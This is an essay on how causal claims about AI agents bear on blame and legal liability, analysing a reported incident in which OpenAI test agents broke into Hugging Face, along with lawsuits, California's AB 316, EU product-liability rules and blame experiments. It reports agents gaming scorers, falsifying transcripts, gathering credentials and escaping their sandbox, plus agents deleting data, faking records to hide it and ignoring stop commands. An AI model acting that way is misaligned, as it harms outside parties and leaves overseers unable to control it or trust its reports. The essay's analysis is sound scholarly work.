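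Perhaps participants said "caused" when they meant "is to blame for". To check, Hitchcock and Knobe tested 3,422 people on stories in which something breaks a norm but nobody deserves blame for the outcome. In one, a hospital doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist approves it within the rules, and the patient recovers. Participants rated "the doctor's decision caused the recovery" 3.9 on average, and the same statement about the pharmacist 2.5. Since 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale, participants tended not to agree that the doctor caused the recovery, but they rejected that claim less strongly than the one about the pharmacist.

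The other story has no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. It is designed so that only the black wire touches the battery, but one day both do. Participants gave an average rating of 4.9 to the statement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit, and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire. Among the 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy, the averages were 5.3 and 3.5. People don't blame wires, so blame is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

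Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation is that an abnormal event makes people imagine what would have happened if something normal had happened instead. They think this habit is useful because it directs attention to what people should fix. It is usually better to put the red wire back than to move the black one, which might disrupt something else. On this account, naming a cause is close to advising people where to intervene.

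Researchers disagree about how much more than this a causal statement conveys. *Two types of typicality* (2012) defends a "responsibility view" of what people ordinarily mean when they say that an agent caused something, and reports experiments that contradict the more usual account. If that view is right, "the AI caused it" comes close to "the AI is responsible for it", which would make the critic's objection considerably stronger. If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, the speaker still relies on a norm, but implies only that the AI's behaviour departed from it and is a good place to intervene.

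It is hard to predict from these experiments what people will call the cause of the break-in, because each story has one norm-breaker and the Hugging Face incident had at least two. The agents went outside their task, and OpenAI left its monitors off. Which of these looks more abnormal depends on what one expects of AI agents. Newport thinks language models are well known to be unpredictable, so he finds it stranger that the company did not guard against this. Someone who expects software to stay within its instructions will find the agents' behavior stranger. They could agree on everything that happened in July and still name different causes.

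### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Some words describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers often use "cruel" as an example, because calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. Much of the vocabulary for AI agents is similar. "Escape" means getting past a barrier, but it also suggests wanting to get out. "Decide" can mean only that a system took one course of action when others were open, but it also suggests someone who owes us reasons.

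Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts the philosopher Manuel Velasquez's distinction between two ways of talking about companies as if they had intentions. Speakers may be describing the company by analogy with a person, or requiring others to treat it as if it had intentions, as the law commonly does. "The agents decided to attack Hugging Face" could likewise be a convenient description of what the agents did or a proposal to treat them as the wrongdoers.

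People argued longest over the word "rogue". In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". He compared them to a dog told to fetch a ball when somebody has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and its owner has merely underestimated how literally it would take the task. Newport argued more bluntly that people build these systems to get round network restrictions and break into servers, so he saw a sloppy company rather than a "rogue" agent.

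Eryk Salvaggio made a similar argument in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published after the August reports. He pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the models' safety mechanisms, given them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left a route to the internet through the server they installed software from. He preferred "off leash" to "rogue". He also argued that attributing a mind to the system affects how people interpret what it did. For example, "1,200 agents" sounds like a crowd, but OpenAI was mostly running many copies of one model.

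The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström replied to Buckley in *Going rogue*. He granted that the models had kept the objective OpenAI gave them, but he thought it deeply misleading to say that they "didn't go rogue". He compared the case to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make paperclips that pursues this objective to the point of catastrophe. It would not have "gone rogue" in Buckley's sense either. Saying that an AI "didn't go rogue" normally reassures people, and Häggström objected that it cannot do so if it is also true of a machine that destroys the world. Scott Alexander made the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, writing that an AI "only doing what it was told" is how misalignment was always going to work.

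Buckley and Häggström agree that the models did not start with a malicious agenda, and that OpenAI did not want them to attack Hugging Face. Much of their dispute is about which of these facts "rogue" refers to. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said the word fits if it means behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means malicious goals of the model's own. Alexander reported that the writer Samuel Hammond uses the word in a narrower sense.

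| What "rogue" could mean | Does it fit the Hugging Face agents? |
|---|---|
| The system has developed malicious goals of its own (the sense Buckley rejects) | Nothing published so far suggests it |
| The system's behaviour went far beyond what its developers intended (Hobbhahn) | Yes |
| The system has left its servers and is acting to evade human control (Hammond) | No, according to Hammond, who called this case misbehaviour |

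Separating the senses still leaves some disagreements about facts. One is whether the agents stuck to the objective they were given, as both Buckley and Häggström said in July. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, the blogger ndurner repeated a description of this view, that the models were "means-misaligned" and not "ends-misaligned", meaning that they pursued the goal OpenAI had set but used forbidden methods.

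The August reports make that formula doubtful for some of the agents, though it is roughly right for the group. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and begun to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. An agent that gives up its own score in this way is not maximising the score OpenAI set for it. But the group mostly wanted a trick that would get everyone a pass, which is not far from the original objective.

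Hammond's sense of "rogue" also leaves open a factual question about what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to alter records of what they had done, which sounds like evading control. They usually targeted the automated scorer. Better evidence could change that finding, but no evidence could show that Hammond's definition is the correct one.

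The largest factual disagreement is about whether careful engineering will keep containing systems that pursue goals in this way as they become more capable. Newport thought that most people had little to worry about, while Häggström called the incident the clearest warning shot so far. The events of July cannot settle the question, because OpenAI's engineering was not careful enough to make them a fair test.

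Replacing a word like "rogue" with another term does not remove the value judgement. ndurner reports that the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf thinks "rogue" and "loss of control" wrongly imply machine agency, and that "faulty incentives" would be more accurate. But "faulty" is also a criticism, in this case of the company. Alan Woodward, another cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue" and then that its way out was "to cheat". Cheating means breaking a rule to gain an advantage, so Woodward had replaced one judgement with another.

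### A claim that can be tested

Someone who defends the descriptive question can drop the terms "rogue" and "the cause", and claim only that the system reliably works towards a particular outcome and that its developers did not want that outcome. Investigators can test each part of this claim.

If a system works towards X, we would expect it to pursue X by whatever methods are available. Wijk and colleagues found evidence of this kind when they sorted the agents' projects. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to exploit with easier ones, some tried to tamper with the scorer, and others tried to falsify their transcripts. These methods have little in common except that any of them might have earned a passing mark. If the agents had only ever searched for hidden files, a habit left over from training would explain their behaviour just as well as a goal of passing.

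A single incident is weaker evidence than a controlled test, and METR wants companies to investigate such incidents more systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the central questions would be which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

The claim also leaves open which factor was the cause. Suppose that OpenAI's staff would have stopped the tests if a monitor had alerted them. A rough equation for the break-in then has the same form as the one for the pens: *B* = *G* × *M*, where *B* is the break-in, *G* is the agents' pursuit of an unintended goal and *M* is the absence of monitoring. Establishing *G* gives an investigator no evidence against *M*. Lipton held that whether an effect would have happened without some factor is a more factual matter than whether that factor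 is a cause or a mere condition. The second judgement depends on which contrast the inquirer has in mind, what background they take for granted and how broadly they describe the effect. He thought none of these affects the first.

Hitchcock and Knobe illustrate a complication with a murder. Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup waits, ready to do the same if Assassin fails. Assassin's act causes the death, although Victim would have died without it. At Hugging Face there were hundreds of possible backups, so the break-in would probably have gone ahead without any particular agent. Hitchcock and Knobe mention one promising way to treat such cases, which is to ask what would have happened in a more normal situation with no Backup. Normality then helps decide what counts as *a* cause, as well as what counts as *the* cause. The defender can avoid the difficulty by asking about all the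 agents together. If none of them had worked towards fooling the scorer, they would very probably not have broken into Hugging Face.

An investigator has to make some choices that evidence cannot settle. "Getting a passing mark", "fooling the scorer" and "gaining access to servers" all describe things the agents worked towards, and the investigator has to choose which of them to ask about. The investigator also has to set a threshold for "reliably", which means deciding how many of a model's agents must pursue X before it counts as the model's goal. For example, OpenAI quotes agents that found the message board, called the attack unethical and refused to join. Someone who fears the next incident will probably set a lower threshold than someone who doesn't. But both can use the same published rate, and if each has stated a threshold, neither has to dispute the other's result.

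The objection therefore shows that people need values to ask the causal-agency question, since they must decide which goals are worth looking for and whose wishes to compare them with. It does not show that the answer, once they have decided, contradicts a claim that the company is accountable. The norms in the objection concern what is normal for an agent and what lay within its task, not what a company owes to outsiders.

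The objection is stronger against a statement that names the cause. In the pen experiment, participants disagreed that the assistant had caused the problem even when nobody asked them about the professor. Hitchcock and Knobe took this as a sign that people see causal claims as competing to some extent. A spokesperson who says that "the cause was misaligned model behaviour" is claiming more than that the models pursued an unintended goal. Someone who thinks the cause was a monitor that nobody had switched on has good reason to hear this as disagreement.

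## How findings about a system's goals change who is liable

A court deciding whether OpenAI was careless would want to know about its agents' unintended goal, because the goal is evidence of what the company should have expected and of what would have stopped the agents. This is evidential dependence, and the evidence can help either side.

### Duty and breach

Negligence law covers harm that people cause through carelessness. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". To win, a claimant usually has to prove duty, breach, factual cause, foreseeability and damage.

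Suppose that Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence. The case is hypothetical, but the published facts are detailed enough to work through it.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure someone. The agents' goal matters little to whether a developer owes this duty. California's rule covers injury to "another" and does not mention a contract, so it probably wouldn't matter whether Hugging Face was OpenAI's customer. At most, a finding about goals adds to the people a developer should consider. If a company has reason to think its test agents look for answers outside the test, the people at risk include anyone who might hold the answers.

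Breach means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and a finding about goals matters most here. Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known American formula for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Under his formula, skipping a precaution is careless if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm without it, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L* (*B* < *P* × *L*).

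As an illustration, with figures unrelated to OpenAI's real costs, monitoring a set of tests costs $2 million and a break-out would cost outsiders $100 million. If the chance of a break-out is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 million, which is less than the cost of monitoring, so leaving monitoring off is not a breach. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $5 million and leaving monitoring off is a breach. The answer changes at 2 per cent, where the expected loss equals the cost of monitoring.

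Now suppose the engineers first estimate *P* at 1 per cent, then learn from earlier tests that their agents often leave the assigned task and look for answers elsewhere. They have to raise their estimate. If it passes 2 per cent, they need monitors they could reasonably have done without a month before. If the developer had reason to know about this tendency, the fact that the AI pursued a goal nobody intended can make the developer negligent, even though it sounds like an excuse.

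Hugging Face could point out that one team at OpenAI noticed warning signs in late May, before other staff restarted the evaluations in July, and argue that *P* was much higher by then than it had seemed in April. OpenAI could reply that the staff who decided to restart the evaluations didn't know about the warning signs. That reply is not very strong, because courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their company, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless.

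Evidence can also change the other two quantities. Agents that share tricks on a message board can do more damage than the same number working alone, which raises *L*. OpenAI had already built monitors, which lowers *B* because switching on an existing tool is usually less of a burden than inventing one. Running the agents with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software would have made a break-in much less likely, but it might also have made the test a poorer measure of what the models can do, and that loss counts toward *B*.

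A lawsuit over a very different harm relies mainly on *B*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her epilepsy medicine over about 25 days. Their lawyers point to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for its models' behavior. Under those rules, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The complaint argues that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the article appeared. A hard rule may also be easier to apply to copyright than to medicine. Still, a company that has built a safeguard for one purpose will find it harder to argue that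 it could not have built a similar one for another.

### Cause, foreseeability and damage

A claimant who proves carelessness must also prove factual cause. This usually means showing that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the carelessness.

This requires refining Hand's sum to include only the loss that the precaution would have prevented, because precautions rarely remove a risk altogether. Suppose that monitors would stop 45 per cent of break-outs. If the risk of a break-out is 5 per cent, the monitors save $2.25 million on average, which is more than they cost, so leaving them off is careless. But any particular break-out would probably have happened even with the monitors on, so under the ordinary rule the claimant loses.

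| Chance of a break-out | Share that monitors would stop | Average loss avoided | Is leaving them off a breach? | Would they probably have stopped this break-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $1 million | No | Yes |
| 5% | 100% | $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 45% | $2.25 million | Yes | No |
| 5% | 30% | $1.5 million | No | No |

Only in the second row does the claimant get past both breach and factual cause.

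Evidence about goals can help the developer at this step. A system that pursues a goal will try another route if the first is closed. If Hugging Face complained that OpenAI had left the agents a route to the internet through the server they installed software from, OpenAI could answer that hundreds of persistent agents would have found another way out. The persistence that raised *P* in the argument about breach would then weaken the claim that closing this route would have prevented the harm.

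The same answer is weaker against a complaint about monitoring, because someone who receives an alarm can stop the whole test, whichever route the agents are using. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have raised the alarm in time therefore helps a claimant, though less so if the monitors available in July were weaker.

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm, even if they couldn't have predicted the details. A lot therefore depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Hardly anyone could have guessed that agents would attack a company that hosts AI models in order to learn how an automated scorer worked. But a court that described the harm as a break-in at another company could more easily find it foreseeable, because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software.

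Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that until researchers solve the problem of alignment, people should "always expect such gaps between what humans want and what AIs do". This claim favours a broad description. If it is right, a developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable merely because its system turned out to have an unintended goal. It doesn't follow that every harm is foreseeable. A developer could expect a shopping agent to misread an order now and then without expecting it to break into a bank.

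A finding about a system's goals helps least in proving damage. The claimant has to prove a loss, and replacing a stolen password costs the same whether an agent was looking for it or found it by accident. Knowing the goal may still help investigators decide where to look. Some of the July agents collected credentials that might be useful to the group, so Hugging Face would have good reason to replace every credential the agents could have reached and include the expense in its claim.

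### Harm nobody could have expected

A finding about a system's goals can fully explain a harm without helping the claimant. Suppose that a developer keeps its test agents apart by every method known at the time and monitors them. The agents nevertheless signal to one another through the timing of their requests to a public clock, which no researcher had thought possible. Together they overload the clock's server, and a telephone company that depends on it loses service for a day. Investigators later reconstruct the agents' unintended goal and the signals they used to pursue it. But before the accident nobody had a reason to put *P* above 1 per cent, so the developer was not careless.

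Judges faced a similar problem long before AI. In 1947 a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two patients at an English hospital. The staff had stored the glass ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), Lord Denning warned against looking at the accident with "1954 spectacles", and the Court of Appeal held that the staff had not been negligent because the danger was not known in 1947.

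One reason for this rule is that people cannot guard against a danger they have no way of knowing about. Another is that a break-out can look inevitable in hindsight, which distorts *P*. If *P* had really been 100 per cent, any precaution costing less than $100 million would have been compulsory, and developers who judged themselves by that standard could hardly run any tests.

Courts ask what a reasonable company would have found out, not just what the developer actually knew, because otherwise a company could protect itself from liability by not looking. OpenAI's late discovery that cheating had increased during training therefore counts against it only if a careful company would have looked sooner.

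Each published finding about what agents pursue also raises the standard of care for every developer who could have read it. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that since July models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others have hacked companies "without the knowledge of their creators". A developer whose agents did the same a year later could still say that it hadn't known what they were doing, but would struggle to say that nobody could have expected it.

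### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines turn this occasional excuse into a general problem. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The rules governing a learning machine's behaviour can change while it is running, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can, in principle, predict everything it will do. It would therefore be unfair to hold either responsible for behaviour they could not have predicted, and if the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is. Matthias thought society had to accept this gap or stop using such machines, and he did not consider the second option realistic.

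Harm from an unintended goal can seem unpredictable, since the people who built the system may not have known that it would pursue that goal. One reply is that they can predict a general risk without predicting the specific outcome. Someone who sets off fireworks in a dry field can't predict which bush will catch fire, but can predict a fire. Likewise, a developer may know that a system could pursue goals nobody chose, without knowing which ones. That developer still controls the decision to release the system, even if they can't control its later behaviour.

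This reply closes the gap only where releasing the system was careless. In the case of the public clock, the developer took every reasonable precaution, so nobody is morally to blame. Whether that counts as a "gap" is partly a matter of taste. People accept that nobody is to blame when lightning burns down a barn, but they find it harder to accept when the damage comes from something that appeared to be trying to cause it, or at least did not avoid it.

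Another reply is that the law can require someone to pay compensation without blaming anyone. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by three members of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, modelled on medieval English animal law. They sort AI systems by risk and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. In this scheme, a city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian. It may give wrong answers, but its owner must correct them and compensate anyone they harm. A system that helps to choose which emergency patients a hospital treats first is more like a pit bull. It needs closer regulation, but it also has an owner. Neither owner needs to have predicted the particular mistake to be liable.

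The proposal is weaker when nobody owns the system. Under this scheme, a freely available model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is more like a fox, which has no owner. If one of the copies does serious damage, the victim may have nobody to claim compensation from.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". They used published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions that can produce such an arrangement, and found 17 of those conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In the incident they studied, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent operated under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

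This is a serious problem, but it differs from Matthias's because somebody presumably set the agent running and may well have been careless, but the victim cannot find them. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues also say that accountability is impossible only under the current arrangement, so their conclusion is compatible with reforms such as requiring operators to register their agents.

Arbel and colleagues would go further by creating "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that people own and AI systems run. Such a corporation could own property, which a court could take away. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to a human owner, to address the problem of unidentified operators. They also want courts to deter the AI systems themselves, because they expect agents to do harm that their owners could not reasonably have prevented. If an agent needs money and computing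 power for its goals, the threat of losing them should make it more careful. But a corporation with few assets could not compensate many victims.

In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) takes a position between those who see a gap everywhere and those who see none. He thinks the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control".

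*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who spent days building software with a coding agent made by Replit, and wrote his most important limits in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up four thousand users to cover the damage. This was delegation, though a poor sort. Huang points out that users authorise a whole task, but the software checks each operation separately, so an agent can take a series of permitted steps to a result that nobody approved. A court could still ask whether the investor gave the agent too much access, and whether Replit should have built a check on the result.

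In the other incident, a researcher at Meta had let an agent sort her email, and it began to delete messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she shut the process down by hand. By then she was no longer delegating anything, so it would make little sense to ask whether she was supervising carefully. Because she had lost control, a court would have to ask whether earlier decisions were careful, such as hers to connect the agent to her email and the developer's to release an agent that did not reliably stop. That question may have no good answer if the user and developer each reasonably relied on the other.

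### "The AI did it" as a defence

A company might try to avoid these questions by arguing that its system's actions are not the company's actions. Air Canada came close to arguing this in a dispute over a few hundred dollars.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Another page of the website gave the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

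In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal (Rivers, 2024) said this amounted to arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are often attributed to Air Canada itself, including in a news report that the California committee quoted.

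Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He then found negligent misrepresentation, whose elements closely resemble those of ordinary negligence. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost C$650.88. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02.

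Rivers did not ask why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, and Air Canada had supplied no information about how it worked. If the airline had shown that it tested the chatbot thoroughly and that no reasonable test would have caught the error, Rivers might have found that it had taken reasonable care. The decision therefore clearly rejects the argument that a chatbot is separate from the company that uses it, but it is weak evidence of how a tribunal would treat the argument that the company could not have expected the error. It also carries little weight as precedent because it is a small-claims ruling.

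California has since dealt with both arguments in a statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, passed as Assembly Bill 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges harm from AI that the defendant "developed, modified, or used", the defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

An early version of the bill stopped there. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system, even where it bore on causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. The objection still had some effect. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence would remain,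 according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The Senate then passed the bill 38 to 0, and the governor signed it on 13 October, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The final text preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of the comparative fault of other people or organisations. The drafting is slightly untidy, since foreseeability is usually part of what the plaintiff must prove, not a defence. But it is fairly clear that OpenAI cannot argue that it is not liable because the agents acted on their own. It can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the attack, that the agents would have escaped even with the monitors on, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

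California's AB 316 prevents defendants from relying on a rule that companies are not liable for goals they did not intend, but it leaves the facts about the agents' goal available as evidence. This distinction closely matches the difference between logical conflict and evidential dependence. The law restricts only defendants, so a plaintiff can still prove that a system acted autonomously to show that the developer should have watched it more closely.

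Courts will have to decide where the forbidden argument ends and the permitted one begins. A lawyer who spends a week on the agents' strange and unexpected behaviour is presenting evidence of foreseeability, but jurors may take it to mean that the AI did it. Experiments could test whether this lowers the blame they place on the company. The section's wording may also cause difficulty in California's own suit over the July attack. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the section does not apply when the state is suing.

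The statute's practical importance is uncertain. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said the bill would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which estimates what bills will cost, thought that removing a defence might improve plaintiffs' chances and bring more cases to court. The supporter reads the text better, but the statute could still encourage people to sue even if it changes few verdicts.

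### Pointing to a person

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company protects itself by drawing attention to a person, whereas critics of talk about machine agency usually fear that such talk will protect companies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for negligence and for strict product liability, under which even a careful maker can be liable for a defective product.

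OpenAI replied in November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing as also attributing the harm to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". A report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which forbade asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm.

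"Misuse" in that filing covers use that the maker had prohibited or did not expect, whatever the user intended. California's AB 316 would not bar this defence, because it attributes the harm to the user's conduct rather than to an autonomous machine. The defence bears on causation, foreseeability and the fault of another person, all of which the statute leaves open.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the parents' claim that the death was no "glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design. They did not want to describe a machine with its own aims, since they would then also have had to prove that OpenAI should have known about an unintended goal. They alleged that the company's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find "unforeseeable use" hard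 to defend, at least for the conversations that followed the first flags.

Demanding that investigators look at people instead of models does not by itself favour the victims of a harm, because the effect depends on which people the investigators look at. The question will come up again, because OpenAI has said that a California court coordinated a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

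### Liability without carelessness in the European Union

Most of the arguments so far depend on what a careful company would have known. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes that question much less important. It obliges member states to adopt common rules on defective products, including software, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

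Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. Suppose a family buys an AI assistant to keep the house quiet at night, and it learns to switch off the smoke alarm. In a negligence case, the family would have to show that the developer should have expected something like this. Under the directive, it is enough that people are entitled to expect a household assistant to leave the smoke alarm on. The unintended goal helps to prove the defect, and it mostly doesn't matter that the developer was surprised by it.

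The family may not need to reconstruct the system's goal. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. It must also presume a defect if the defendant disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption, which gives it a reason to find out and explain what its system was doing.

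A manufacturer can still escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This test is stricter than ordinary foreseeability because it depends on what science could have revealed, not on what a reasonable company would have noticed. The developer in the public clock case might succeed with this defence, but a developer whose system cheated in a way researchers had already described almost certainly would not. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

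European Union law also treats a third party's conduct differently from the victim's. An act or omission by a third party does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so a developer could not reduce its liability by pointing to a hacker who exploited the defect. The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate that liability, which leaves room for a defence like the one in *Raine*.

These rules would have been of little use to Jake Moffatt or Hugging Face. They cover death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes, so they do not cover paying too much for a flight. Only natural persons can be injured persons under the directive. If somebody else's agents break into a company's servers, the company still has to rely on national law, where it may well have to prove that the developer was careless.

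## Whether blame placed on an AI system is taken off people

California's AB 316 stops a company from arguing that its AI caused a harm autonomously, but jurors could still blame the company less because they blame the AI. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people shift blame this way by having them read short stories in which an AI system does harm and then say who is to blame.

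The ideal experiment would tell two groups the same facts about a company and change only how blameworthy its AI seems. This is hard to do because describing the AI as more independent usually requires describing some person as less active.

### Shares and ratings

Researchers ask about blame in two ways, and the result can depend on which one they use. Some ask participants to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility among everyone involved. Others ask them to rate each party separately, often from 0 to 100, with no fixed total.

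Suppose a juror gives a company 80 points of blame for a harm and a user 20. She then learns that the AI was pursuing a goal nobody intended, and decides that it deserves 40 points, without changing her mind about the company or the user. If she rates each party on a separate scale, she can report 80, 20 and 40. If she has to divide 100 per cent of the blame among them, the company's share becomes 80/140, or 57 per cent, while the AI gets 29 per cent and the user 14. The company's share falls by 23 percentage points, although she blames the company as much as before.

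When shares of blame must add up to 100, a larger share for the AI leaves less for the people in the story. A fall in a company's share is therefore poor evidence of displacement. A fall in a separate rating is better evidence, because separate ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total. Although no real verdict form lists an AI system among the parties, shares are closer to a verdict in one respect. A jury that apportions damages has to divide a fixed loss, whereas a participant who gives ratings can give everybody 80.

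### Ratings of a user, an AI and its developer

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants for separate ratings in five online studies. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

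Fifty people read this version. On average, they rated the AI 80.4 and Brown 42.2 as causes of the outcome. For blame, they gave the AI 78.4 and Brown 45. The two blame ratings add up to about 123, which would have been impossible if people had been asked to divide 100% of the blame between the AI and Brown.

These participants blamed the AI more than Brown, but that does not mean the AI's involvement reduced the blame placed on him. People tend to name whatever broke a norm as the cause, and here the AI broke into the bank after Brown asked for something harmless. To show that blame was displaced, we would need to see Brown's rating change while his conduct stayed the same.

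In later studies Carro and Lagnado changed the story in several ways. The average blame ratings were as follows.

| What happens in the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| The AI hacks the bank to gain influence for itself | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
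| Brown orders the hack, and the developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses to hack, and the developer had not tested it enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Brown asks for money, and the story describes the AI as two components | 28 | 70 and 79 | not in the story |

When Brown ordered the hack, his blame score was 87 and the AI's was 47. When he only asked for money, his was 50 and the AI's was 74. Brown's conduct was much worse when he gave the order. People who blame him less for a vague request than for ordering a crime are responding to a relevant difference, so their answers can be explained without assuming that blame shifted from him to the AI.

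The version in which the AI acts for itself is more informative. Brown tells the AI only that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank. The AI has chosen the goal as well as the method, and Brown has asked for nothing, yet both ratings barely change. If people moved blame to an AI in proportion to its independence, Brown's rating should have fallen. His rating of 49 is also a little strange, since he only described his plans. Perhaps some participants chose the middle of the scale because they weren't sure.

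An AI may take even less blame off a person than a human accomplice would. Carro and Lagnado compare the ordered hack with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which one person instigated a harm and another carried it out. Participants in that experiment generally saw the person who carried out the harm as the cause. When an AI carried out the hack, participants gave the human who ordered it a larger causal role than the AI (82 versus 62). In another study, the AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown received 94 for blame, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same decision.

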